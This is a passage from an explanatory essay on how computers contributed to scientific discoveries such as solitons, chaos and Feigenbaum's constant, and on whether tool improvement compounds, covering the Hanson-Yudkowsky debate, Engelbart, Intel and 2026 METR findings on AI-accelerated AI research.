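where xₙ is how far that mass has moved from its resting place. The part in round brackets comes from the ideal springs. The part with α is the correction, and they kept it to about a tenth of the rest. They expected the correction to leak energy out of the fundamental until every mode had, on average, an equal share. Physicists assume this kind of sharing when they explain how things reach a steady temperature. Fermi wanted to know how long it would take.

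John Pasta, a physicist, helped plan the program. Mary Tsingou, a young mathematician at the laboratory, coded it and ran it on MANIAC, which had five kilobytes of memory. According to *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (Chazottes and Monticelli, 2022), the chain simulation ran at night because the machine was used for weapons work during the day.

At first the energy spread as predicted, into the second mode and then the third, but then the spreading stopped. In *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I*, Fermi, Pasta and Ulam (1955) report that at one point the second mode held more energy than all the others combined, and that the fundamental mode later returned to within one per cent of its starting value. (An article in American Scientist (2009) puts the returning energy at 97 per cent.) A fault in the program was unlikely, because they checked that the total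 energy stayed constant, and a chain with ideal springs behaved correctly to within about one per cent even after 10,000 steps. Some critics thought the runs had been too short, but in 1972 Tsingou and James Tuck published far longer ones in which the energy still kept coming back.

Ulam thought that nobody could have done the calculation with pencil and paper or with mechanical calculators. By a rough count, moving one mass forward by one time step takes about three multiplications and seven additions, or nearly five minutes at the hand speeds in Nordhaus's study. The best-known run had 32 masses and about 30,000 steps, so one person working by hand would have needed about 40 working years. But twenty people with desk calculators 18 times as fast as hand calculation, Nordhaus's median for 1900–1939, could have finished in about six weeks.

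Los Alamos had a group of that size, so the run was possible without a computer. But it is hard to imagine the laboratory tying up its whole computing staff for six weeks over a question about springs whose answer Fermi thought he knew. MANIAC cut the labor enough to make the experiment worth trying on a hunch.

In the Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou experiment, people supplied the question, the simplified model and the code. They also had to explain the result, which took much longer. *Dispersive Fractalization in Linear and Nonlinear Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou Lattices* (2020) calls the experiment one of the very first done on a computer and certainly the first to produce novel behaviour, which is a safer claim than calling it the first of all.

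### Solitons

In the early 1960s Martin Kruskal, a mathematician and physicist at Princeton, and the physicist Norman Zabusky of Bell Telephone Laboratories returned to the chain. Kruskal treated it as a continuous line instead of separate masses, and derived an equation for waves travelling along it:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + δ² ∂³u/∂x³ = 0

Here u is the height of the wave at position x and time t. The middle term makes high parts travel faster than low ones, so the front of a wave steepens. The last term spreads waves out, and δ sets how strongly. The two later realised that the Dutch physicists Diederik Korteweg and Gustav de Vries had published this equation in 1895. It described a wave that the engineer John Scott Russell had followed on horseback for a mile or two along a Scottish canal in the 1830s. Korteweg and de Vries had solved the equation for a single hump that keeps its shape, but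 had not found the general solution.

Zabusky and Kruskal could not solve it on paper either. With the programmer Gary Deem, they ran it on IBM 709 and 7090 computers at Bell, starting from a smooth cosine wave. Zabusky and Kruskal (1965) report in *Interaction of "Solitons" in a Collisionless Plasma* that the wave steepened, ripples grew behind the front, and each ripple became a separate hump, with the taller humps moving faster. When a tall hump caught up with a short one, they merged briefly and then separated almost unchanged in size and shape. This surprised physicists, who expected nonlinear waves to break each other up. Zabusky and Kruskal named the humps solitons, with the same ending as electron and proton, because they kept their identity like particles.

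Solitons also explained why the chain nearly returned to its starting state. In the Bell calculation, the humps spread out at their different speeds. After about 30 times as long as the wave took to steepen, nearly all of them came back into step and almost rebuilt the starting wave.

Russell saw the hump, and Korteweg and de Vries solved for it on paper, before computers. According to Allen (2008), he and John Adlam had also studied, in the 1950s, the plasma waves that interested Zabusky and Kruskal. The new finding from the computer was that the humps survive collisions. In 1967 Kruskal and three colleagues found an exact way of solving the equation, on paper. A mathematician with enough insight could presumably have found this method in 1900, but would have had little reason to look for it.

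The explanation has since changed. Lepri and colleagues now attribute the energy's return to the chain's close resemblance to one that the physicist Morikazu Toda devised in 1967, which has exact solutions. The original chain's energy does eventually spread, as Fermi expected, but only slowly and after the chain has behaved like Toda's for a very long time.

### Rounded numbers

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted a common forecasting method that assumed tomorrow's weather depends linearly on today's. To test it fairly, he needed artificial weather that never repeated itself. In the winter of 1961 he was generating some from a dozen nonlinear equations on a Royal McBee LGP-30, a slow, desk-sized computer. Margaret Hamilton and then Ellen Fetter wrote his programs.

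One day Lorenz wanted to look at part of a run again, so he typed in the numbers from an earlier printout and went for coffee. When he came back, the simulated weather looked nothing like the original run. He suspected a failing vacuum tube, but the machine had calculated with six decimal places and printed only three. He had typed 0.506, for example, where the machine had held 0.506127.

Lorenz expected a small error to stay small, but it doubled about every four simulated days. At that rate, an error of one part in 4,000 grows as large as the quantity itself after about twelve doublings, or 48 days, and Lorenz did find that the two runs lost all resemblance in the second month. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would therefore extend a forecast by only ten doublings, or 40 days, and in this model no improvement in measurement would keep a forecast accurate indefinitely.

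Lorenz then looked for the simplest equations that would do the same, and settled on three:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = 28x − y − xz, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The Lorenz equations are a simplified model of a fluid heated from below. Their solutions never settle or repeat. From almost any starting point, they eventually wind around a shape with two wings, passing from one wing to the other at seemingly random moments. Lorenz published this in a meteorological journal in 1963, but few physicists and mathematicians noticed for nearly ten years. In 1998 Warwick Tucker proved that the equations really do produce the shape seen in the computer pictures.

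At the time, nobody would have been surprised to see an unreliable computer print nonsense. Chazottes and Monticelli think Lorenz's stroke of genius was that he didn't blame the machine or treat the effect as a quirk of his own equations. In a passage they quote, Lorenz wrote that a computer cannot prove a theorem but can suggest one that people might not otherwise have suspected.

### A constant from a pocket calculator

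A biologist might model a population by supposing that next year's size depends on this year's as follows:

next x = r x(1 − x)

Here x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible, and r measures how fast it breeds. When r is below 3, the population settles at a steady level. Just above 3, it alternates between two levels, and as r increases further it cycles among four, eight, sixteen and so on. Beyond about 3.57, its behaviour can be chaotic.

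In August 1975 Mitchell Feigenbaum, a physicist at Los Alamos, used an HP-65 programmable calculator to work out the values of r at which these doublings happen. The table gives those values and how many times smaller each gap between them is than the one before.

| New cycle length | Value of r | Gap from previous value | Previous gap ÷ this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.000000 | | |
| 4 | 3.449490 | 0.449490 | |
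| 8 | 3.544090 | 0.094601 | 4.751 |
| 16 | 3.564407 | 0.020317 | 4.656 |
| 32 | 3.568759 | 0.004352 | 4.668 |
| 64 | 3.569692 | 0.000932 | 4.669 |

Feigenbaum calculated a closely related set of values, at which each cycle is most stable, but the gaps between them shrink by the same ratio. The HP-65 was so slow that he had to wait for each longer cycle, and by his account the waiting helped. To save time, he tried to guess the next value before starting the machine, which meant looking for a pattern. He noticed that the gaps were shrinking by a steady factor of about 4.669. With a fast computer, he would have had a complete list of values without needing to guess.

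A few weeks later Feigenbaum tried a different formula, with a sine in place of x(1 − x), and got 4.669 again. This was unexpected, because the values of r depend on the formula and there was no obvious reason why the ratio should not. He spent the next few years explaining it with methods that physicists had devised for melting, boiling and similar changes. Pierre Coullet and Charles Tresser in Nice found the same thing independently, on a desktop Hewlett-Packard with a plotter. In 1979 Albert Libchaber and colleagues saw the doublings in a box of liquid helium heated from below.

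A patient person could have done the arithmetic in 1900, and the Finnish mathematician Pekka Myrberg had studied such doublings in the decades before Feigenbaum. Oscar Lanford, who proved many of Feigenbaum's conjectures with a computer's help, thought the theory could have come long before "if anyone had suspected that there was anything worth studying". But he calls the computers' part crucial. On this account, computers gave people a reason to look, and the mathematics came afterwards.

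### Counting points on curves

Around 1960 the mathematicians Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used EDSAC, Cambridge University's room-sized computer, to study an old kind of problem in number theory. The problem is to find the fractions x and y that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − dx, where d is a whole number. Some values of d give only a few solutions, and others give infinitely many. When there are infinitely many, one can build them all from a finite set, and the rank is the number of independent solutions that set needs. Mathematicians had no general way of finding the rank.

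Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer turned to an easier problem, counting the solutions in whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for a prime number p, when multiples of p are ignored. With d = 1 and p = 5, for example, there are seven solutions, and mathematicians add one more, a "point at infinity", to make eight. The number of possibilities is always finite, but checking them is slow and tedious for large primes, so they used EDSAC.

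They did this for five values of d with known ranks, from 0 to 4. Birch divided each count by its prime and multiplied the results for all primes up to a limit X. On suitable graph paper, the product followed a nearly straight line whose slope was the rank. They conjectured that the product behaves like a constant times (log X) raised to the power of the rank. If so, counts that a machine can do one prime at a time give information about an infinite set of fractions.

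People did the division and multiplication and chose the graph paper, while EDSAC supplied enough points for a pattern to show. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture has since become one of the most important open problems in mathematics. *Quand l'intelligence artificielle s'attaque aux sept énigmes mathématiques du millénaire* (Bellal, 2026) reports that it was still open in November 2026, with a partial result under review.

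### Infinities and the electron

Physicists used computers differently in particle theory, to work out what followed from promising laws. In 1967 Steven Weinberg proposed a single theory of electromagnetism and the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. Sheldon Glashow and Abdus Salam had reached similar ideas. Few people paid attention, because calculations with such theories gave infinite answers beyond the first approximation. Many physicists doubted that anyone could remove the infinities.

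Martinus Veltman, in Utrecht, thought it might be possible. One correction could involve thousands of terms, so he relied on his algebra program, Schoonschip, running on large computers of the 1960s. In 1971 his student Gerard 't Hooft found a way to build theories of this type whose infinities ought to cancel. As Veltman told the story, he put 't Hooft's formulas into Schoonschip and they nearly worked. After the two corrected a numerical factor, he said, the infinities cancelled completely. They proved the general result on paper and shared the 1999 Nobel Prize in Physics for it.

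With Schoonschip, Veltman could work for years on cancellations that he could hardly have followed by hand, and he could quickly test his student's idea. The program did not supply the theory or the proof, and in 1972 Benjamin Lee and Jean Zinn-Justin gave proofs that didn't depend on it. Physicists then took the electroweak theory seriously, and in 1983 experimenters found the particles it predicted. This is the only case here in which computing helped establish a new basic law, although people had written the law down first.

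Without such a program, physicists made an error in calculating the electron's magnetism. An electron is a tiny magnet, slightly stronger than the simplest quantum theory predicts. In 1948 Julian Schwinger calculated most of the excess, about 0.00116 of the magnet's strength. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll worked out the next correction by hand, a number times (α/π)², where α is about 1/137. They got −2.973 for that number, but the correct value is −0.328.

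Their mistake changed the predicted excess from 0.0011596 to 0.0011454. Like Einstein's slip over rotation, it lasted for years partly because the result looked right. A 1952 measurement gave 0.001146, almost exactly the wrong answer, with a margin of error that nearly reached the right one. In 1956 a more precise measurement gave 0.001168. André Petermann and Charles Sommerfield then separately redid the calculation, and in 1957 both got −0.328.

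Later corrections needed computers. The third involves 72 diagrams, each standing for a long integral, and the fifth has 12,672. Theory and measurement now agree on the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion. Computers did not eliminate mistakes, though, and in 2007 physicists who had programmed a computer to write code for the integrals found an error in the accepted fourth correction. Nobody had to change the underlying theory, which dates from the 1940s.

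### Colliding black holes

Computers also helped physicists study gravity, whose equations fit on one line but can't be solved exactly for most situations. In *The GRAPE-4, a Teraflops Stellar Dynamics Computer*, Hut argues that faster computing brought a "qualitative shift", in which astronomers stopped asking one detailed question at a time and began to model whole systems and study the results like an experimenter. One of his examples is the Digital Orrery, a special-purpose computer from 1984. Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom used it to simulate the motion of the outer planets over 845 million years. In 1988 they announced that Pluto's orbit is chaotic, with tiny differences growing nearly threefold every 20 million years or so. This result followed from Newton's laws, long a model of predictability, but nobody had been able to calculate it before.

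Two black holes that circle each other lose energy to gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time, and eventually merge. Physicists could approximate the slow approach and the merged hole's final vibrations well by hand, but not the collision itself. In 1964 Susan Hahn and Richard Lindquist tried to compute the collision on an IBM 7090, but their solution lost accuracy before the holes had merged. Other researchers kept trying for four decades.

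Faster computers alone were not enough. Some of Einstein's equations describe how space changes from one moment to the next, and the rest set conditions that space must meet at every moment. An exact solution that meets these conditions at the start will always meet them, but a computer's rounding errors break them slightly, and in the usual form of the equations these small violations grew until the program failed. The infinite curvature inside each black hole also caused problems.

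In 2005 Frans Pretorius simulated two black holes through an orbit, their merger and the aftermath. He rewrote the equations so that violations of their constraints died away, and he left the inside of each black hole out of the calculation. Within months two other groups did the same by a different method. The median machine in Nordhaus's data became nearly 300,000 times as fast between the 1960s and the early 2000s. Hahn and Lindquist could not have run Pretorius's program on a 1960s machine, but physicists with fast machines in the 1990s had also failed, because they lacked a good form of the equations.

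The gravitational wave from a black hole merger turned out to be simpler than some had expected, a rising chirp that fades quickly. In September 2015 the LIGO detectors in the United States recorded one. A search that assumed no particular shape found it first. Physicists then compared it with calculated waves and concluded that black holes of about 36 and 29 times the Sun's mass had merged into one of 62, releasing the other three solar masses as gravitational waves. Of the cases here, this is the strongest candidate for work that could not have been done by hand. It confirmed general relativity but did not change the theory's concepts.

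### Four colours

The four-colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians had suspected it since 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They listed more than 1,800 arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that each arrangement could be replaced with something smaller, and that a four-colouring of the resulting map could be carried back to the original. The smallest map that needs five colours could therefore be coloured with four, which is a contradiction, so no map needs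 five. The checking took about 1,200 hours.

The strategy came from people, chiefly from earlier work by Heinrich Heesch. The answer surprised hardly anyone, and the proof did not give mathematicians a new way to think about maps. Some disliked it for that reason, and because nobody could check it by reading. The AI proofs of 2026 have raised the complaint again. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten calls one of them a very important milestone but thinks it is unlikely to change how physicists work.

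### Which cases changed basic concepts

Someone who thinks calculation was never the hard part can accept all of this and still object that none of it is a discovery like relativity. The chain, the weather model and Pluto all obey Newton's laws, and the black holes obey Einstein's. Weinberg had written down his theory four years before anybody checked it with Schoonschip. In none of these cases did a computer run lead anyone to a new basic law of nature, which seriously limits the claim that computers changed fundamental science.

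But relativity also changed concepts, and in this respect chaos is comparable. Physicists had generally assumed that anyone who knows the laws exactly and the starting point approximately can predict the future approximately. Lorenz's three equations are a simple counterexample, and they changed what it means for a law to determine what happens.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had already found by hand, in about 1890, that simple laws can produce very tangled motion. He was studying three bodies under gravity, and he later wrote that small differences at the start can make prediction impossible. People who doubt that computers changed fundamental science can credit this discovery to pure thought. Their opponents can answer that most physicists ignored the idea for some seventy years, until computers made it easy to see and repeat. Both seem right, because Poincaré did not need a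 computer to make the discovery, but few others could use it without one.

Solitons and Feigenbaum's constant changed concepts on a smaller scale. Before 1965 physicists did not think that waves could collide and keep their shape, and before 1975 nobody knew that the same number could appear as unrelated formulas approach chaos. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture gave number theorists a new goal, though it is still unproven. Calculating the electron's magnetism, the black-hole collision and Pluto's orbit was hard, as was proving the four-colour theorem, but these results did not change the basic concepts of their fields.

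Whether computers changed fundamental science therefore depends heavily on what counts as basic. If Einstein-style research has to change the known laws of nature, none of these cases qualifies, though the electroweak theory comes closest. If changing the concepts of a field is enough, chaos qualifies, and solitons and Feigenbaum's constant probably do too. This second test is hard to apply to chaos, however, because the study of chaos was hardly a field before Lorenz. The rest of the definition fits Lorenz and Feigenbaum well. Each worked almost alone, used short, simple equations, and reasoned from the machine's results.

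These cases are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often a computer gives anyone a new idea. They do show that computing speed was not what mattered most. Lorenz's desk-sized computer and Feigenbaum's calculator were weak even by the standards of their day, and MANIAC had less memory than a small picture file uses now. Simulating the black-hole collision took far more powerful machines and changed no basic concept.

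## The case that the gain is real but does not build on itself

Lorenz and Feigenbaum each made an important discovery with a modest machine, but neither discovery helped anyone build a better machine. People who hold the middle view of computers in research think this is typical. If better tools made people much quicker at inventing still better ones, the gains would compound, but in their view that has not happened.

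Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses the improved tools to improve them again, and repeats this until it can "take over the world". He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it.

### Engelbart's loop

Engelbart planned for such a loop from the start. In his 1962 report he recommended giving the first new tools to computer programmers, partly because faster programming would speed up the research programme's own work. His team at the Stanford Research Institute then built the tools and used them. In 1968 he showed them to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, in the first public demonstration of the mouse. He also showed on-screen text editing, linked documents and video conferencing.

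Hanson thought Engelbart had nearly ideal conditions for a runaway. Engelbart understood very early that computer tools help to make one another, described many of those tools in detail, and led a skilled team for years. But no runaway followed. His laboratory lost funding in the 1970s, some of his staff moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and most people got their first mouse from another company in the 1980s or later.

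Some of Hanson's readers blamed weak business skills and equipment that was hard to learn, such as the team's one-handed keyboard. These are good reasons why Engelbart did not dominate the market, but they do not explain why his own staff, who had the tools years before anyone else, did not invent faster and faster. Another reader thought Engelbart's plan had more or less succeeded, because the internet and search engines are the tool he wanted, even though thousands of other people built them.

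Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's tools helped with the easy part of thinking. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting text on a screen beats retyping it. But if he overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into using the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20 per cent shrinks to 2 per cent, because the writer still has to think of good sentences and good arguments. Licklider's record of his own hours, most of which went on routine work, suggests that the routine share was larger than this example implies. But an hour of routine work may contribute much less to a discovery than an hour of thought.

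Yudkowsky compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a number called k gives how many further fissions each fission causes on average. For tools, k is the fraction of each improvement that comes back as a further improvement. If the first improvement is G, the total is

G(1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = G/(1 − k), as long as k is below one.

With k at 0.1, a gain of 20 per cent ends up as about 22 per cent. With k at 0.9 it ends up as 200 per cent, and with k at one or above it grows without limit. Yudkowsky put Engelbart's k far below one. He compared the mouse to a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A programmer can run a compiler on its own code, and it may come out 50 per cent faster, but running it on itself again makes it no faster.

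He also pointed out that a small team gets most of its technology from outside. If Engelbart's laboratory produced only 1 per cent of the progress it used, making its own work 50 per cent more productive would have raised its overall rate of progress by half a per cent. Even if a boost of 50 per cent had led to a second of 10 per cent and a third of 1 per cent, the team would have become only about 67 per cent more productive, far too little to outpace a world with a thousand times as many people.

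These figures are illustrations, and neither man measured k. The point about small teams also only explains why Engelbart's group did not pull ahead of everyone else. The world produces all its own technology, so a feedback loop too weak to notice in one laboratory might still operate across an economy.

### Spending the coupon

Yudkowsky (2008) uses a story in *Sustained Strong Recursion* to explain what he means by a loop. A man earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. When a friend urges him to invest, he buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year in interest, and he plans to spend the interest every year. He has used his earnings to raise his earning power, and he thinks this is the recursion his friend was talking about. But his total earnings after t years have gone from 100,000t to 100,500t dollars, a slightly steeper straight line.

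To get a curve, he has to reinvest. If he starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and puts 80 per cent of each coupon into more bonds, his holding y follows

dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y

and grows by about 4 per cent a year. After 50 years his coupons come to about $35,500 a year, compared with $5,000 if he had spent them all.

To test for a strong loop, Yudkowsky imagines that $10,000 falls out of the sky. A man who buys one $100 bond a year whatever happens will earn no more in the long run. A man who invests half of whatever he finds will permanently earn more. A man between these extremes invests 0.1 per cent of everything he earns, including interest. He has a loop, but at 5 per cent interest his income would take about 14,000 years to double. So we can conclude very little from finding a loop in the history of tools until someone estimates how strong it is.

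### Intel's engineers

Yudkowsky then applied the windfall test to computer chips. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every 18 months, a trend called Moore's law. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on the blog, had argued that the trend was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky asked how much slower Intel would progress if its engineers could use only computers from 1998, and how much faster if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the speed without learning how the machines worked. He guessed that the pace would barely change, with a doubling taking "seventeen instead of eighteen months, nineteen instead of eighteen months".

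Ten years of Moore's law is between six and seven doublings, so the sealed boxes would be about a hundred times as powerful as the engineers' own machines. Yudkowsky guesses that a hundredfold increase in computing power would make progress about 6 per cent faster, which is a little under 1 per cent for each doubling. This loop is like that of the man who invests 0.1 per cent.

By 2018, Intel's engineers had far faster computers than in 2008, but the company was making slower progress. In 2015 its chief executive said a new generation of chips now took closer to two and a half years than two, and the next one came out years late. Nobody knows how late it would have been with older machines, so this does not confirm the guess. It does show that a hundredfold gain in a tool can fail to speed up a field whose problems are getting harder.

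Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and invited corrections from anyone who had. A commenter called Jed, who had spent two years in the part of Intel that develops manufacturing processes, replied that more computing power sped up progress, probably in close to direct proportion. A chip's speed depends on its slowest signal paths, which engineers find by simulating the physics. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Intel also could not easily replace one fast processor with many slow ones, because few people could write software that used many processors well.

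When Yudkowsky asked for a rough figure, Jed estimated that computers from ten years ahead could speed up Intel's design work by a factor of hundreds. But the number of transistors on a chip depends mostly on manufacturing, which needs physical experiments that computers do not speed up much. To be cautious, Jed assumed that computing power made no difference to manufacturing. Jed expected Intel to try more radical designs, since it would have little reason to keep redesigning the same sort of chip at that speed.

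Jed concluded that Yudkowsky's claim was wrong, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had not known how much Intel relied on simulating physics. Even so, Jed's cautious estimate leaves the number of transistors growing at much the same rate as before. The two men were measuring different things. The gain Jed described is mostly that engineers could attempt designs they would otherwise have avoided. Jed also said that the time needed to design a chip had stayed about the same while chips became hundreds of times more complicated, so the extra computing power had gone into coping with the complexity.

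Another commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would buy more of the old machines and link them together. But even if the commenter was right, the objection shows only that engineers depend on their computers, not that better computers would make them much faster. A house painter can't reach the gable without a ladder, but a stronger ladder won't get it painted any sooner. The objection counts heavily against the guess of 19 months and hardly at all against the guess of 17, and only the second matters for whether progress builds on itself from here.

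### Using computers and running on them

For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined a second Intel whose engineers are copies of human minds running as software on the chips they design. He called the scenario unrealistic and meant it only to illustrate a strong feedback loop.

Let t be ordinary time and y the time that the engineers experience. In the real world the two are the same, and with suitable units the speed of chips s follows

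s = eᵗ

Yudkowsky assumed that what drives the improvement is the time engineers spend working on it. In the second Intel, s therefore grows with y, and because the engineers run on the chips, s is also the rate at which they experience time:

dy/dt = s = eʸ

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then work twice as fast, so the second takes nine months of ordinary time and the third four and a half. All the doublings together take 36 months, or about 26 if the chips speed up smoothly instead of in steps. No physical machine could do infinite work, so the real curve would have to flatten.

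The windfall test now gives a very different result. Chips from six doublings ahead would make the second Intel progress 64 times as fast in ordinary time, but would speed up the real Intel by only about 5 per cent, if Yudkowsky's guess is right. Ten years in which nobody could improve the chips would also matter much less, because engineers running 64 times as fast as people would get through them in about eight weeks of ordinary time.

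Hanson did not accept this definition of recursion. He had taken the word to mean a loop in which several things each help the next to grow, and he pointed out that such loops need not accelerate. He thought Yudkowsky's equation left out features that even the simplest economic models of growth include. When Yudkowsky rephrased the question as whether a change in computing power would have a "tremendous" or "fractional" effect, Hanson asked where the line between them was, and Yudkowsky never gave one in that discussion. The equations above and k provide a line for a single quantity, but real research has many inputs, and a tool may improve some greatly and others not at all, as in Jed's account of Intel.

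### Has the loop been running all along?

Tyler thought Yudkowsky had made the wrong calculation. He agreed that Intel's chips have only a small direct effect on Intel, but said they also help the people who write its software, make its monitors and post information that its engineers read. He regarded Intel as one part of a civilisation that has been improving itself for thousands of years. He credited machines and culture with all the progress from mud huts to spaceships, since human brains have hardly changed.

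If he is right, the past trend already includes the feedback, because engineers in the 1990s designed chips with computers that engineers in the 1980s had designed. A forecaster who extends the trend has therefore already counted the feedback, and the objection to adding it again is fair. The objection also widens the experiment, because taking modern computers from everybody would surely do more damage than taking them from Intel.

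But a steady trend is poor evidence that a strong loop exists. Moore's law would look the same if computers barely helped engineers and their problems stayed equally hard, or if computers helped them enormously and their problems became harder at the same rate. Yudkowsky suggested a third possibility, that Intel spends whatever it takes to produce the improvement its customers will pay for. Tyler's examples show how much people have gained from their tools in total, and that total can be large even if each of many improvements did little to speed up the next.

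Yudkowsky returned to the question in a 2013 online discussion, where he suggested a quick way to tell whether people or equipment are holding a laboratory back, which is to ask whether it runs all night, with researchers sometimes standing idle until the results come in. If it runs from nine to five, researchers who didn't have to eat or sleep could speed it up at least threefold.

Several scientists replied that their experiments or programs did run all night. One had spent three months building an experiment and then almost a year collecting data from it round the clock. Another used to start a program in the afternoon and read the output the next morning, and was now writing software that might make such programs a hundred times faster. Yudkowsky agreed that there was no obvious way to speed up laboratories like these by speeding up their researchers, though he still expected some gain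 up to a point. Tyler objected that engineers build computers to be fast, so a computer that spends most of its time waiting for people may still be contributing a great deal.

The replies came from whoever happened to be reading, so they do not show how common such laboratories are, but they do show that waiting for machines limits some research. Einstein had no laboratory and no equipment that ran overnight, so by this test people were the limit in his case. The same test implies that a faster calculator would have sped Feigenbaum up, yet he thought the waiting had helped him, and a researcher who is waiting may still be thinking.

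### Automating AI research

AI systems that do AI research would come close to the engineers in Yudkowsky's illustration, who run on their own chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if AI could do every part of that research. They assumed a fixed amount of hardware, to leave out the slow construction of chip factories, and considered only software improvements, such as better training methods.

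In their model, better software lets a company run more and better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

A simplified version shows how the two balance. Suppose that doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

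| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 96 months | 15.5 years |

The loop exists in all three rows, but progress accelerates only in the first. Eth and Davidson argued that the real r is probably above one. They estimated that the software behind language models had doubled in efficiency about every six months, which they judged to be faster than the growth in the number of people working on it.

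Counting people may give researchers too much credit, however, because the computing power available for their experiments also grew quickly in those years. A fixed stock of chips would limit how many experiments the AI researchers could run, and training each new system can take months. Eth and Davidson considered both obstacles serious but thought that more efficient software could shorten experiments and training runs. Their evidence from other kinds of algorithm is mixed. Close to half of the types in one survey hardly improved over several decades.

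Some newer methods also help only in very large training runs, and a company with fixed hardware could not keep making its runs larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agreed that this weakens the case for a feedback loop, but probably only slightly, based on his guess about how often companies measure their progress.

### What METR found in 2026

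METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to study whether this feedback has begun. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the models' scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this, and it attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI.

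Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI's share of the acceleration is about 80 per cent, and adds that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

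Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what users of a previous model had reported a few months earlier. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, and argues that this implies each researcher had become more than twice as productive. So a gain of eight times in code merged, or twelve times in self-reported productivity, goes with a gain of about two times in the progress of the models. Yudkowsky's typewriter argument predicts this kind of shrinkage, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

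METR's other finding, sometimes confused with the first, concerns OpenAI. Language models first learn by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining, and the loss measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts METR's range at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

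The sevenfold figure is a rate, so it does not show what caused the acceleration. The 80 per cent share applies to benchmark scores at Anthropic and cannot be carried over to the loss at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and "only in a smaller part" to automation. It adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

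The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a similar explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the bend in the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this. According to Techkoll, two broad indices of what AI models can do show no matching bend.

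The evidence from Anthropic is stronger, but it may show a one-time gain instead of one that builds on itself. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, before AI agents were much use to researchers. The usual explanation is a new training method in which models practise reasoning on a large scale. If Anthropic adopted that method later, the doubling of its models' rate of improvement in late 2025 could have the same cause.

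Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more impressed. He splits the loop into three steps: better models do more research work, more work produces more effective research, and more research produces better models. He thinks METR's findings make the first step look much stronger than he had believed. They also rule out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop the second step almost at once, since progress had already doubled. But he thinks the shortage may still slow progress later, and that an accelerating loop is "far from inevitable".

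If a new training method caused the doubling, progress should settle at the higher rate, as the man's income did after he bought his one bond. If AI tools caused it and the feedback loop is strong, better tools should produce a second doubling in less time than the first took.

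## How much faster the whole goes when one part is speeded up

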